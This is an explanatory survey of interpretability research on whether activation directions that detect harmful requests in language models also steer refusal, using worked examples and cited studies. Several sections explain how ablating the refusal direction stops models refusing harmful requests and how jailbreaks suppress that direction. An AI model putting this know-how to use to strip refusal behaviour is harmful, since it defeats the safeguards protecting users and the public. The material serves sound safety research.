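# Are harm-detection and behaviour-steering directions in language models independent?

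## What are detection directions and steering directions?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chat models are language models trained further to answer users, which includes complying with ordinary requests and refusing harmful ones. The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes a request and writes a reply. Anyone with a copy of the model can read or change these numbers while it runs. Safety researchers read activations to detect whether a request is harmful, and change them to make a model refuse or to stop it from refusing.

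Detection and steering both usually use a direction, which is a vector in the space of possible activations. Researchers project activations onto a detection direction to tell whether a property is present. They add a steering direction to activations, or remove it from them, to change the output. Researchers have very often used a single vector for both, though it is not obvious that they should.

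### What a direction is

A model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(l)}$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from that token and the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector acts as a running total that every later layer can use, called the residual stream.

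An activation is a point in a space of, typically, a few thousand dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis says that concepts correspond to directions in that space. The classic example comes from older word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man", so one gender vector leads from either female word to its male counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples (language models arrange the days of the week in a circle). The weak version is much more likely to be true, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular concept has a direction.

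How accurately a direction detects a concept can depend heavily on how the concept is defined, as an experiment in the same survey shows. Nanda and colleagues studied a small model that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Linear classifiers trained on its activations were 62 to 75% accurate at telling whether a stone was white or black, but 99% accurate at telling whether it was "mine" or "yours". So a model can have an accurate direction for one concept and a poor one for a closely related concept, and "harmful" and "to be refused" are also closely related.

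A second distinction, which Lee and colleagues draw following earlier work by Park and colleagues, is between the claim that a linear classifier can measure a concept and the claim that adding a vector can change it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) infers control from representation in a single sentence: if one direction encodes a feature, then adding or subtracting that direction gives direct control over it. This inference is plausible, but it adds a claim about control to a claim about representation.

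### Reading and steering with one vector

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, illustrate the standard recipe with two requests, "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a cake". They took 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmless ones, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

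$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

$H$ is the harmful set and $S$ is the harmless (safe) set. Each layer has its own difference in means, $r$. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat r$ with the same direction.

To use the vector as a detector, one projects the activation of a new request onto it and compares the result with a threshold $\tau$:

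$$s(x) = \hat r^{\top} h(x), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ as harmful if } s(x) > \tau$$

A linear probe works similarly. It computes $w^{\top}h(x) + b$, but a training procedure chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to classify labelled examples as well as possible, whereas the difference in means takes its weights from two averages.

Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, and that harmful requests averaged (5, 5) and harmless ones (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the bomb request has the activation (6, 4), its reading is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8. If the cake request has the activation (3, 1), its reading is 2.6. The averages have readings of 7 and 2, so a threshold halfway between them, at 4.5, flags the bomb request but not the cake request.

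Steering uses the same vector and changes the activation before the remaining layers run. In activation addition one adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat r$$

With $\alpha = 5$ the cake request moves to (6, 5) and now reads 7.6, further along than the average harmful request. If the vector works as a steering direction, the model will decline to explain how to make a cake. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

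$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r$$

The bomb request becomes (1.92, −1.44), which gives a reading of exactly 0. This change is meant to make the model answer the request. However, harmless requests in this example have an average reading of 2, not 0. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem in small early experiments, where zeroing the component noticeably damaged performance, so they replaced the original value with the harmless average.

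Researchers use vectors to detect and steer many properties besides harm. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores a character trait by projecting a model's layer-20 activations, averaged over its response, onto a vector for that trait. It then steers at the same layer to strengthen or weaken the trait while the model plays games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checks that adding a refusal vector to the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B causes refusals and that removing it prevents them. It also uses the vector for detection, by taking the cosine between the vector and each question's activation. This cosine is the projection divided by the length of the activation.

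### Why the token position matters

Every activation belongs to a token, so extracting a direction requires choosing which token's activations to use. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation can reflect the whole request only from the request's last token onward. In a chat prompt, the software wraps the request in a template, which adds a few fixed markers after the user's text to close the user's turn and open the model's. The two obvious candidates are therefore the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt.

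However, they do not necessarily carry the same information. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset, with and without the closing markers. Without the markers, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-chat-7B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2-Instruct-7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-Instruct-8B. The researchers suggest that models may not form a refusal signal until they process the markers.

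The drop in refusal rates alone is weaker evidence than it looks. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar drop in two models and attributed it to the unfamiliar format. A chat model that receives a prompt without its usual ending may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to refusal. The paper also measured refusal features directly with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many more-specific features. These features were most active on the closing tokens, and their activation fell sharply when the tokens were missing. This supports the idea that refusal builds up late in the prompt, though the refusal rates alone do not establish it.

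Two teams can use the same recipe on the same model and prompts and get different vectors because they recorded activations at different tokens. No token position is standard. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B.

### How the refusal direction became a harm detector

Most of this work goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, and kept the vector that best switched refusal off and on with little other effect. When they ablated this vector at every layer and token, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added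 it at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

The result was striking because one direction per model was enough to control a behaviour that developers had worked hard to train in. Later work has qualified it in two ways. First, removing the direction has side effects. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablated difference-in-means directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, fell by between 3 and just over 8 points. The test's questions are not harmful requests, so the directions probably carry something besides refusal.

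Later studies have also challenged the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions were geometrically distinct. But steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. "The refusal direction" therefore usually means the vector produced by the 2024 recipe.

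That recipe sorts prompts by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model refused. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and allowed that it might represent something like harm or danger. Yu and colleagues describe the same kind of vector as a "linear predictor of input harmfulness". They applied four jailbreak methods (ways of rewording or extending a harmful request so that the model complies) to 400 requests on three chat models, and found that successful attacks moved activations against the refusal direction far more than chance would explain. Restoring the original value along that direction made the attacks largely fail. They concluded that jailbreaks work by making harmful requests look benign to the model. But the result would fit equally well if the attacks suppressed refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm.

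The terms have shifted as a result. Wollschläger and colleagues call the harmful-minus-harmless vector a "harmfulness direction" in the same passage that explains how to suppress refusal with it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses a different contrast for what it calls a refusal direction. It subtracts the average for prompts that the model did not refuse from the average for prompts that it did, citing the 2024 work for its method.

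Zhao and colleagues observe that earlier work often assumes the same direction both distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and makes the model refuse. The assumption is understandable, because harm and refusal go together almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts. In the experiment with the closing markers, the three models refused 96 to 100% of the harmful instructions when the prompt had its usual form. A difference in means over such prompts mixes whatever represents harm with whatever prepares a refusal. Separating them requires prompts where one occurs without the other, such as a harmful request that a jailbreak gets past the model, or a harmless one that the model refuses because of its wording (a risk with questions like "how to kill the lights in my room?"). Using such prompts, Zhao and colleagues argue that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

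### Three meanings of "independent"

"Independent" has several meanings in this literature, and two directions that differ may be independent in one sense but not in another.

Two directions can be independent geometrically, statistically or causally. In a town whose houses all stand along one straight road running from south-west to north-east, north and east are geometrically independent because they are at right angles, wherever the houses are. They are not statistically independent, because if you know how far north a resident lives, you can work out how far east she lives. Causal independence depends on whether moving in one direction also changes your position in the other. A driver who goes a kilometre further north also ends up a kilometre further east, because she has to follow the road. A helicopter pilot can fly due north without getting any further east, so for the pilot the two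 directions are causally independent, even though the houses' positions are just as correlated.

The angle between the two extracted vectors depends only on the vectors, but the readings along them also depend on the activations of actual prompts, and the effect of an edit depends on the rest of the network. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that a right angle between two vectors does not determine whether the readings along them are statistically dependent. In its example, activations are spread evenly over a sphere, so a large reading along one axis limits how large the reading along a perpendicular axis can be, and each reading therefore carries information about the other.

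The gap between the geometric and the causal sense is easier to miss, because there is a piece of algebra that seems to close it. If $r$ and $v$ are unit vectors at a right angle, then ablating $v$ leaves the reading along $r$ untouched:

$$r^{\top}\left(h - v v^{\top} h\right) = r^{\top} h \quad \text{when } r^{\top} v = 0$$

This is exact only at the point where the edit happens. Every later layer computes its contribution from the edited activation, so that contribution may well change along $r$. Finding out whether it does requires intervening on the running model.

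Researchers nevertheless often present findings of one kind as findings of another. Wollschläger and colleagues remark that a right angle between directions is often taken as a sign of causal independence. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes an example of how this can mislead. Park and colleagues had reported that concepts which can vary separately have perpendicular vectors, under a measure of angle designed for the purpose. Other researchers then pointed out that even randomly chosen concepts have nearly perpendicular vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the right angles were much weaker evidence than they had seemed.

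## Should the best detector also be the best steering direction?

Even if a concept has a single true direction in the model, the vector that detects it best need not be the one that steers best, because activations also vary in ways unrelated to the concept. A good detector gives little weight to the directions in which activations vary most, while a steering vector may need to change activations along those directions.

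Suppose harmful requests are on average both longer and more hostile than harmless ones, but length varies enormously from one request to the next. Length is then poor evidence of harm, so a detector should rely mostly on hostility. But turning a typical harmless request into a typical harmful one would mean changing both its length and its hostility.

### The direction that separates two classes best

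Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference in means between two classes of activations. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how widely activations of the same class spread around their average in each direction. If one projects activations onto a vector $w$, the average readings of the two classes differ by $w^{\top}\Delta\mu$, and the readings within a class have variance $w^{\top}\Sigma_W w$. A natural measure of separation is

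$$J(w) = \frac{(w^{\top}\Delta\mu)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma_W w}$$

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed choosing the $w$ that maximises this ratio. Its length makes no difference, so one can fix $w^{\top}\Delta\mu = 1$ and make the denominator as small as possible. At the minimum, the gradient of the denominator, $2\Sigma_W w$, must be a multiple of $\Delta\mu$. Solving for $w$ gives Fisher's discriminant:

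$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The discriminant points the same way as the difference in means, $\Delta\mu$, only if multiplying $\Delta\mu$ by $\Sigma_W$ leaves its direction unchanged. This happens if the within-class spread of activations is equal in every direction, or if $\Delta\mu$ lies along one of the principal axes of that spread. The two directions are always less than 90 degrees apart, because $\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is positive, so adding the discriminant to an activation always moves it at least partly along $\Delta\mu$.

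In a two-dimensional example, harmless activations average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (2, 1), so the difference in means is (2, 1). In both classes, the first entry has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The discriminant is proportional to (2/4, 1/0.25), or (0.5, 4), which is about 56 degrees from the difference in means.

We can compare the two directions as detectors by their AUC, the probability that a random harmful activation has a higher reading than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). Along (2, 1), the class averages are 5 apart and the readings have a standard deviation of about 4.03, so the gap is 1.24 standard deviations. If the activations follow normal distributions, this gives an AUC of about 0.81. Along (0.5, 4), the averages are also 5 apart, but the standard deviation is only 2.24, so the gap is 2.24 standard deviations and the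 AUC is about 0.94.

For steering, the difference between the averages works better than the discriminant. Adding that difference, (2, 1), to the harmless average gives the harmful average exactly, which no multiple of the discriminant, (0.5, 4), can do. Moving along the discriminant until the detector's reading matches that of the harmful average leads to about (0.15, 1.23), where the first entry has covered less than a tenth of the distance to its harmful average. If refusal in later layers depends on the first entry, the steering will mostly fail.

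### Features that overlap

A second example shows more directly how detection and steering can differ when a concept has one true direction. Suppose a model represents harm along $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and medical subject matter along $v_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, so that an activation is $a v_1 + b v_2$, where $a$ is the amount of harm and $b$ is the amount of medicine. The true harm direction, $v_1$, is a poor detector because a harmless question about medicine also projects strongly onto it.

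A detector whose reading depends on harm but not on medicine must be perpendicular to $v_2$. The vector (0.6, −0.8) meets this condition, and its reading is $0.6a$ for any $b$. But this vector equals $1.67 v_1 - 1.33 v_2$, so adding it to an activation raises the amount of harm and also lowers the amount of medicine. Adding $v_1$ instead changes only harm.

If the classes differed on average only in harm, and the amount of medicine varied widely within each, the difference in means would lie along $v_1$ and Fisher's discriminant would be close to (0.6, −0.8). But the difference in means, which is the usual steering vector, isolates harm only when the classes match on average in everything else. If the harmful prompts had 1 more unit of harm and 0.5 more of medicine, the difference in means would be $v_1 + 0.5v_2$, and steering with it would change both harm and medicine, although the discriminant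 would hardly change.

### Why steering usually uses the difference in means

There is also a theoretical argument for the difference in means. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of activations, one from a response that shows the desired behaviour ($h_+$) and one from a response that shows the opposite ($h_-$). They look for the single vector $v$ that best carries the second onto the first, by minimising

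$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$$

The point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so the best $v$ is the average of $h_+ - h_-$, which is the difference in means. This holds for any distribution of pairs whose averages exist.

The proof is sound, but its objective measures how well a vector reproduces activations, whereas someone who steers a model wants to change its output. Later layers may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and hardly at all to a large change in another. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the difference in means changes behaviour most effectively.

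Im and Li tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. They compared the difference in means with the weights of a trained classifier and principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. The difference in means was the most accurate for all seven behaviours. When they steered towards refusal, the model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the difference in means, 80% with the classifier and 64% with the principal component of the differences. For self-awareness, the figures were 80%, 36% and 32%.

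Some of the gap may reflect the lengths of the vectors rather than their directions. Im and Li note that a classifier can find roughly the right direction but give a vector that is much too short. They allowed multipliers only up to 3. Steering more strongly also does more incidental damage to a model, so a fair comparison should hold that damage constant.

### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a comparison of this kind. They also tested the directions between the discriminant and the difference in means, using the family

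$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and $w_\lambda$ is the difference in means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the correction for within-class spread grows. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the first worked example, $\lambda = \tau$ gives a direction about 26 degrees from the difference in means and $\lambda = 10\tau$ gives one about 4 degrees from it.

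The family does not quite reach Fisher's discriminant in practice. The researchers had fewer examples than an activation has dimensions, so their estimate of $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse, and they need a positive $\lambda$ to get an invertible matrix.

They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. The main concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using positive and negative Yelp reviews. They measured detection by AUC on held-out texts, and steering by how much it raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one, or of positive words relative to negative ones. They compared all directions at equal side effects, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

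In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detector was. The ranges below include every tested value within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$, which is close to the best detector, as a percentage of the effect of the difference in means.

| Concept | Model | Best AUC | Best $\lambda$ for detection | Best $\lambda$ for steering | Effect at $\tau$, main test | Effect at $\tau$, matched texts |
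|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 100% | 54% |

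The difference in means was a much worse detector, with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.89. In Gemma, the extreme case, the difference in means had an AUC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet adding it still changed the model's behaviour.

The last column comes from a control experiment that used the same texts for detection and steering, which the main test did not. For sentiment, the main test's detector used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished sentence. With matched texts, directions nearer the difference in means still steered better in all six cases. Gemma's figure is 130% mainly because the difference in means steered only a third as strongly on the new prompts. Gemma's best steering direction was still at $3\tau$ to $10\tau$, beyond the best detector.

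It is less clear whether an intermediate direction can steer better than the difference in means. For sentiment, the best intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% larger effect in the main test. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

The separation itself was more robust. It appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the difference in means did not steer truthfulness at all. The separation also appeared when the researchers rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding the direction to them, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

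Sadeghi and Becker tested whether a push changes behaviour only through its component along the difference in means. If so, the detection end of the family should steer weakly, because its cosine with that direction is only 0.25 to 0.46 and the fixed side effect allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. This calculation predicted the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but was less accurate about their height. For truthfulness at $\lambda = \tau$, it predicted 33% of the effect of the difference in means in both models, but the measured values were 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. So other components of the push sometimes matter too.

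The study covers only three models, of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and none of its concepts is harmfulness or the refusal of harmful requests. A higher likelihood for the true answer does not mean that the model will give that answer. The researchers matched side effects only on neutral text, so two directions that match there could still do different amounts of damage on the task.

### Moving directions between models

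Detection and steering directions also transfer between models in different ways. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, using neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map from model A to model B applies to it directly. A detector is a rule for scoring activations, so using A's detector in B means mapping B's activations back to A and scoring them there. This is equivalent to multiplying the detector by the transpose of the reverse map.

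A change of units shows why the rules differ. Suppose we multiplied the first entry of every activation by ten. The first entry of a steering vector would also have to be multiplied by ten to have the same effect, but the first weight of a detector would have to be divided by ten to give the same score. The angle between the two vectors would generally change too, even though the model itself stayed the same.

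The choice of rule made a large difference. When the researchers mapped Gemma's difference in means into Llama and Qwen using the rule for steering vectors, it had 62 to 81% of the effect of those models' own vectors. When they used the rule for detectors and then steered with the result, it had almost no effect.

When detection and steering each used their own rule, detectors kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUC, while differences in means kept 44 to 93% of the target's steering effect. The detector kept more in 11 of 12 comparisons, but this is suggestive at best, because nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria. Losses are also hard to see in AUC near its ceiling. When the researchers instead measured the gap between classes in standard deviations, detectors kept 65 to 79% of it and kept more than the differences in means in nine comparisons.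 The maps predicted activations less accurately on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral ones, so mapping errors may account for part of the steering loss.

### What the choice costs for harm and refusal

The choice between the two directions seems to matter less for detecting harm. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) computed a Fisher discriminant for harmful and harmless prompts at every layer of several models. Their detector projects the last token's activation at each layer onto that layer's direction, summarises the resulting sequence in seven numbers and passes these to a small neural network.

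They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The discriminant scored 86.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, 86.3 on Mistral-7B and 89.3 on OLMo2-7B. Replacing it with the difference in means lowered the scores by only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

This small gap probably understates the difference between the directions, because the network can combine readings from every layer and compensate for a poor direction at some of them. Even random directions scored 77 to 80, so most of the performance does not depend on a well-chosen direction. The discriminant also requires a good estimate of the covariance. When the researchers inverted the uncorrected estimate, the score on Llama fell to 61.3, well below the scores for random directions. The difference in means avoids this risk because it does not use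 the covariance.

The gap between the directions is wider in a study of a different kind of refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) examined factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B cannot answer correctly, which it sometimes declines and sometimes answers confidently but wrongly. Kazei compared the model's activations just before 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers.

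The difference in means lay almost entirely in the plane of the two directions of greatest variance. A trained linear probe did not, and it was 63 degrees from the difference in means. The wrong answers were also spread out roughly along the line joining the two class averages, much as in the first worked example, where the averages differ most along the axis on which the activations vary most. Kazei found that the difference in means picks up the question's topic and how recent its subject is, while the probe mostly picks up the model's usual opening for a refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff".

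Kazei also trained a vector directly to make the refusal opening more likely, and this vector needed the smallest push of all to steer the model. The direction of a single sparse-autoencoder feature needed the next smallest, about half the push that the probe did. These two vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.27 with the probes and the difference in means. So the best steering direction may be one that neither averaging activations nor training a classifier would find.

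However, this comparison covers only the first word of the reply. Among questions the model had originally answered wrongly, pushing along either the probe or the feature led to a complete refusal only about a third of the time. Kazei also did not test whether these directions match the one that controls refusal of harmful requests.

### When one direction is good enough

A single direction can detect and steer well even when the best detector and the best steering direction differ. For truthfulness in Llama, Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction at $\lambda = 10\tau$ had an AUC within 0.01 of the best and about three-quarters of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment in the main test, the direction at the same setting steered better than the difference in means in all three models. Someone who needs one vector for both uses could reasonably choose a direction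 at this setting.

Their third concept, whether the model could answer a factual question correctly, also supports a shared direction. They judged this from six attempts. Steering with the difference in means towards "unknown" made the models more often say that they did not know. On wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, this rate rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The detection direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. It nearly matched the difference in means in Qwen and Gemma, probably because the best detector for this concept was already closer to the difference in means.

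Behaviours that are easier to detect also tend to be easier to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the difference in means separated the two classes well. This is compatible with the results above, since a behaviour with a clear linear representation may be easy both to detect and to steer, even if slightly different vectors are best for each.

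*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for using one direction for both detection and steering. Hsu and colleagues steered four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks that included refusing toxic requests and complying with harmful ones. They extracted their main directions from a recursive feature machine, a kernel-based classifier. As detectors, these directions were 93 to 97% accurate on average across layers and tasks, compared with 66 to 68% for random directions.

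The choice of direction made little difference when the steering strength was fixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, average success across tasks was 73.8% for the feature machine, 74.3% for logistic regression and 75.9% for the difference in means. When the strength varied with the activation, the feature machine's directions were best or tied for best in every model, and reached 83.6% on Llama-3.1-8B against 77.5% for the difference in means. So directions from a classifier can steer at least as well as the difference in means. But Hsu and colleagues tested only 50 prompts per task and did not hold side effects constant, so these results do not contradict those of Sadeghi and Becker.

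Much of the improvement also came from varying the steering strength. Hsu and colleagues trained a second vector at each layer, and the projection of the activation onto this vector determines how much of the steering direction to add. With the strength varied this way, even random directions became fairly effective, with average success of 63% on Llama-3.1-8B, up from 25% with a fixed strength. The method therefore uses one direction to detect the concept and change the output, and another to set the steering strength.

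The same experiments show that a method can steer well but detect poorly. Hsu and colleagues also used LoRA and ReFT, two fine-tuning methods that train small additions to a model on examples of the desired output. These methods often steered better than a fixed push along the feature machine's directions. But the directions they learned were only 68 to 74% accurate on average as detectors, little better than random directions.

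## Can a direction detect a property perfectly and still fail to steer it?

A direction can separate two kinds of prompt without error and still be a poor way to change how the model responds to them. The most direct study of this concerns made-up facts rather than harm. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small chat model, about places and people that do not exist. A probe could identify the invented names from the model's activations, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time.

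One study measured an angle of about 83 degrees between a direction that detects invented names and a direction for declining to answer, and concluded that detecting and acting are separate computations. Its steering experiments give that conclusion some support, but the angle adds very little, partly because of how the two vectors were built.

### Three directions in one small model

The detection test used 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. At each layer, Galeone and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt and tested it on held-out questions. The probes had an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 of 26 onwards.

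Part of this detection may be easy because invented names are partly recognizable as unusual strings. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer has run, already classifies 83% of the questions correctly. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separates obscure real entities from well-known ones, with an AUC of 0.993, which suggests that the signal tracks how well the model knows an entity. But obscure names are also rare in text, so this result doesn't rule out that the signal tracks how unusual the name is.

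They then built three vectors. The first, which we can call the activation detector, is the difference in means between invented and real names.

The other two come from the model's output weights. To choose the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final activation with a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the result is that token's score, or logit. Adding a token's vector to the activation therefore makes that token more likely. Galeone and colleagues chose a set of tokens $A$ to promote and a set $B$ to suppress, and took

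$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} w_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} w_j$$

where $w_i$ is the output vector of token $i$. They then scaled $d$ to unit length.

For the token detector, $A$ contains cautious ways to open a reply ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") and $B$ contains confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). For the refusal vector, $A$ is "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and $B$ is "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Galeone and colleagues equate this vector with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. But Arditi and colleagues computed theirs from activations on harmful and harmless requests, so there is no particular reason to expect the two to match.

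The token detector had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal vector, which corresponds to the 83-degree angle, and the activation detector had a cosine of −0.06. The AUC of 1.000 is for the logistic probe, so the two headline numbers, the angle and the AUC, describe different vectors, although Galeone and colleagues report an AUC of about 1 for both detectors.

The two detectors also had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two nearly perpendicular vectors can easily detect the same property. Suppose invented and real names differ slightly in each of 2,000 entries of the activation. One detector could add up the first thousand entries and another the second thousand. They would be at a right angle because they have no entries in common, and both could separate the names perfectly.

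Galeone and colleagues therefore describe detection as a class of directions. If they are right, the angle between detection and steering directions depends on which detector one picks. A steering vector is more constrained, since it has to change something that later layers use to choose the output.

### What happened when they steered

Adding the activation detector made the model refuse less and fabricate more. Galeone and colleagues think this vector mostly captures differences in how the prompts are worded. The covariance effect from the previous section cannot explain the result, because the detector is a difference in means, and that effect should make a difference in means better for steering.

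This result also differs from having no effect, because adding a vector that reliably moves behaviour the wrong way still gives some control over it. Subtracting the same vector might have helped.

The token detector, which has the 83-degree angle, steers the model to some extent. When Galeone and colleagues added it at layers 20 to 25 with a strength of 15, fabrication fell from about 70% to about 40% on 100 questions about invented things, and the model did not wrongly refuse any of 50 questions about real things.

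They next tried to improve on it by rotating the token detector towards the refusal vector:

$$d(\theta) = \cos\theta \; d_{\text{det}} + \sin\theta \; d_{\text{ref}\perp}$$

The vector $d_{\text{ref}\perp}$ is the component of the refusal vector perpendicular to the detector, scaled to unit length. At 15 degrees, the detector has a weight of 0.97 and $d_{\text{ref}\perp}$ has a weight of 0.26, so the result is still mostly the detector.

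In a test on 115 new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on 30 subtler ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" The model wrongly refused only one of the 55 questions about real things, a question about a painting by Bosch. At a lower strength of 10, it wrongly refused none of them, but it also refused only 33% of the subtler invented questions.

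These are large improvements, but it's unclear how much the rotation contributed, because the 115-question test did not include the unrotated detector. An earlier comparison included it, using 20 questions about invented things. The model refused 60% of them without steering, 85% with the unrotated detector, 90% with the 15-degree rotation and 80% with the part of the refusal vector perpendicular to the detector. The three steered results differ by only one or two questions, which is too few to show which direction works best, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledge. The detector alone may have produced most of the improvement.

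They also suggest that the model fabricates despite the signal because, late in the network, the activation mostly favours copying the name from the question. At layer 25, the next token had about a 99% probability of being "Nor", the first piece of "Norlandia". Removing the detection component barely changed this. But the copying is even stronger for real names, so it doesn't explain why the model goes wrong on invented ones in particular.

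### Why output format looks different

Galeone and colleagues contrast this with a behaviour where detection and steering seem to coincide. When asked for data in JSON, a common structured format, Gemma 2-2B-it always wraps the output in a code block that opens with three backticks, but it never does so when explicitly told not to. They built a direction by subtracting the output vector for the backticks from the output vector for an opening brace.

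Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 with a strength of 3.5 removed the code block in every test, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activation. Projecting activations onto the same direction also separated output with a code block from output without one almost perfectly.

Galeone and colleagues rejected using the cosine between detection and steering directions to predict whether a detector will steer. The cosine is near 1 for format and 0.12 for fabrication, but the format value is that high only because they used one vector for both purposes. When they built a separate format detector from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that steers format. Measured in the same way, both behaviours have cosines close to the chance level for unrelated vectors (about 0.02 in this model),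 although format is very easy to steer and fabrication is not.

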